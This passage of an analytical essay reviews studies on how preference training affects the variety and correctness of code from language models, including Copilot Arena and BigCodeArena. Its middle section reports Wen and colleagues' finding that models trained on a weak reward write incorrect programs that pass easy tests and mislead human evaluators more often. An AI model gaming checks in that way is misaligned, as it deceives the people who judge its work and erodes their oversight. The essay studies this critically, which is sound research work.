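*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) used a similar prompt on simple questions with many possible answers and found no consistent benefit from the probabilities. With up to 100 answers per question, adding the probabilities raised Llama 8B's coverage of the possible answers from 92.4% to 93.8% but lowered GPT-4o's from 92.8% to 87.2%.

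Jangra and Muresan found gains with verbalized sampling on contest problems. Any training that concentrates probability on one answer would lead to the same gains, so they don't show that biased raters had made the alternatives rare. The Olmo 3 models lost most of their variety before preference training began.

### More distinct programs from a narrower model

The study by Shypula and colleagues provides the most direct evidence on how preference training affects the variety of code. Its open-ended tasks are contest problems with the goal removed.

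They compared preference-trained models with supervised fine-tuned models of the same family and size, using three kinds of prompt. The table gives the differences in units of standard deviation (Cohen's d). A negative number means the preference-trained models scored lower.

| Measure | All programs | Valid programs only |
|---|---|---|
| Share of programs that are valid | +0.97 | – |
| Distinct valid behaviours per 32 attempts | +0.77 | – |
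| Share of pairs that behave differently | – | −1.31 |
| Distance between code embeddings | −1.86 | −1.39 |
| Variety of syntax | −1.30 | −0.32 |
| Variety of wording | −0.83 | −0.05 |

Preference training clearly reduced the variety of syntax and wording across all programs. Among valid programs, both differences are small and not statistically significant, so much of the lost variety was probably in programs that crashed or returned nothing. The rise in duplicate behaviour, however, occurs among the valid programs.

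This is compatible with claims that preference training causes collapse. Those claims are about how similar a model's good outputs are, but the number of distinct behaviours also depends on how many good outputs there are. Here the increase in valid programs outweighed the extra duplicates.

The gain in distinct behaviours was large for models whose last stage was reinforcement learning (d = +2.49), but small and not statistically significant for models trained only with DPO after supervised fine-tuning (d = +0.39). The first figure comes from just three models, all from the Tulu 3 family. When Shypula and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with DPO directly, the number of distinct behaviours was about the same (d = −0.14). The gain in this family therefore probably came mostly from the DPO stage, and the older Tulu 2 models may have lowered the DPO average.

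The study also can't isolate the contribution of human raters, though it shows what a common sequence of training stages does. AI models supplied most of the preferences for Tulu's DPO stage, and Tulu 3's reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could check.

Findings about prose may not hold for code. Preference training increased the variety of wording by 1.48 standard deviations in story writing but reduced it by 0.83 in code. Even within code, the variety of Olmo 3's passing programs, measured by code embeddings, rose during preference training in one line of models and fell in the other.

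### Wrong programs that survive a quick check

Raters can reward an incorrect program if they don't notice the error. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training can make errors harder to notice. In their programming experiment, they had too few human judgements of code to train a reward model, so they replaced those judgements with a reward they designed based on how people check programs.

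In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The substitute reward was therefore 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. The easiest tests were those that the starting model's programs passed most often.

Wen and colleagues first trained DeepSeek-Coder 7B to imitate reference solutions to contest problems from APPS, then used PPO to train it on the substitute reward. Ten students with Python experience judged whether programs from before and after the PPO training were correct, without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes per program, could run it and write their own tests, and earned more for accurate judgements. The researchers counted a program as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, an average of 34.

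| | Before PPO training | After PPO training |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgements that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Incorrect programs that evaluators accepted | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The second row covers only problems that the model failed both before and after the training. The share of programs that evaluators approved rose by 14.3 percentage points after the training, although correctness barely improved. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540), so they had not become careless.

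Wen and colleagues say the model learned to mislead people. A simpler explanation is that training favoured programs that pass easy tests, which are mostly what people write. Incorrect programs from the trained model could pass all three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while incorrect programs from the starting model typically failed the first test. When the researchers used the full test suite as the reward instead, correctness improved and the incorrect programs misled evaluators far less often.

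The later programs were also harder to read. Incorrect ones had fewer helper functions and more complex control flow, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. Typicality bias would predict the opposite if raters favour conventional code. The substitute reward did not depend on how the code looked, whereas real raters might have marked down programs they could not follow.

The same study has some evidence from real human judgements, but only for questions about long texts. On those questions, training with a reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models, raised the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted from 46.7% to 70.2%. Real votes on code could plausibly have a similar effect, but the programming experiment doesn't show this. That experiment also had only ten evaluators, and the rise in the error rate for programs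 was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

A method for detecting incorrect programs from a model's hidden states did little better than guessing on this model. It worked almost perfectly on another model, which its developers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

The experiment also measured how well people judge correctness. Evaluators could run the code and had ten minutes to do so, but their verdicts agreed more with each other (a correlation of 0.63) than with the full test suite (0.49). The correlation between their verdicts and the two easiest tests was 0.59.

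### What developers vote for

Developers at work decide much faster, taking a median of seven seconds in *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The team built an extension for the code editor VS Code that shows two completions from different models, one above the other. The developer accepts one with a keystroke, which counts as a vote, or ignores both and keeps typing. In three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on ten models.

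Chi and colleagues ranked the models by these votes and compared the ranking with those from other evaluations. The correlation was at most 0.1 with most test-based benchmarks, but 0.62 with the coding votes in Chatbot Arena. They conclude that human feedback probably captures aspects of performance that the benchmarks miss. This may be right, but with only ten models, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.65 to be statistically significant, so even 0.62 could be due to chance. The true correlation with the benchmarks could also be well above 0.1.

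Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the tasks. Algorithm problems, which dominate many benchmarks, made up only 18% of the work in Copilot Arena. In addition, 31% of the models' win rates against each other changed substantially between algorithm problems and work on websites and servers, compared with 7% between Python and other languages.

Comparing rankings can't show whether the completions developers accepted were correct. A developer may accept a slightly wrong one because it is quick to fix. Chi and colleagues consider this an advantage of votes, since a test suite would give such a completion no credit. A training reward based on votes would partly measure how useful a draft is, so a model could earn it with an incorrect program.

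In *BigCodeArena*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) let people try the programs before voting. Their platform runs both models' code and shows the results side by side, because people often misjudge code they have only read. In one example, two programs for an image gallery look equally reasonable as text, but only one produces a working page. Over five months, the platform collected more than 14,000 conversations. The main analysis uses 4,731 votes from conversations in which the code ran and the user made at least two requests.

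Zhuo and colleagues also asked AI models to predict these votes. Most models were more accurate when they could see the results of running the code, such as screenshots, which suggests that people voted partly on what the programs did. This experiment doesn't show how often people chose a correct program, because it compared the models' predictions with the votes.

Running the code helps people tell a working program from a broken one, but it may not show them how two working programs differ. A user who tries a travel planner sees the same page whether its code uses a loop or recursion, unless one is noticeably slower. If developers trained a model on votes from users who had only run the programs, the reward would often be the same for both algorithms, as it is with tests. In BigCodeArena, users could also vote separately on efficiency and maintainability, which could reveal preferences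 between working programs.

None of these studies trained a model on human judgements of code and then counted the algorithms it used. Researchers could first show programmers pairs of correct programs that use different algorithms, and check whether they prefer the one to which a base model assigns higher probability. They could then train one copy of a model on those preferences and another on test results, using the same tasks, and compare their default solutions.
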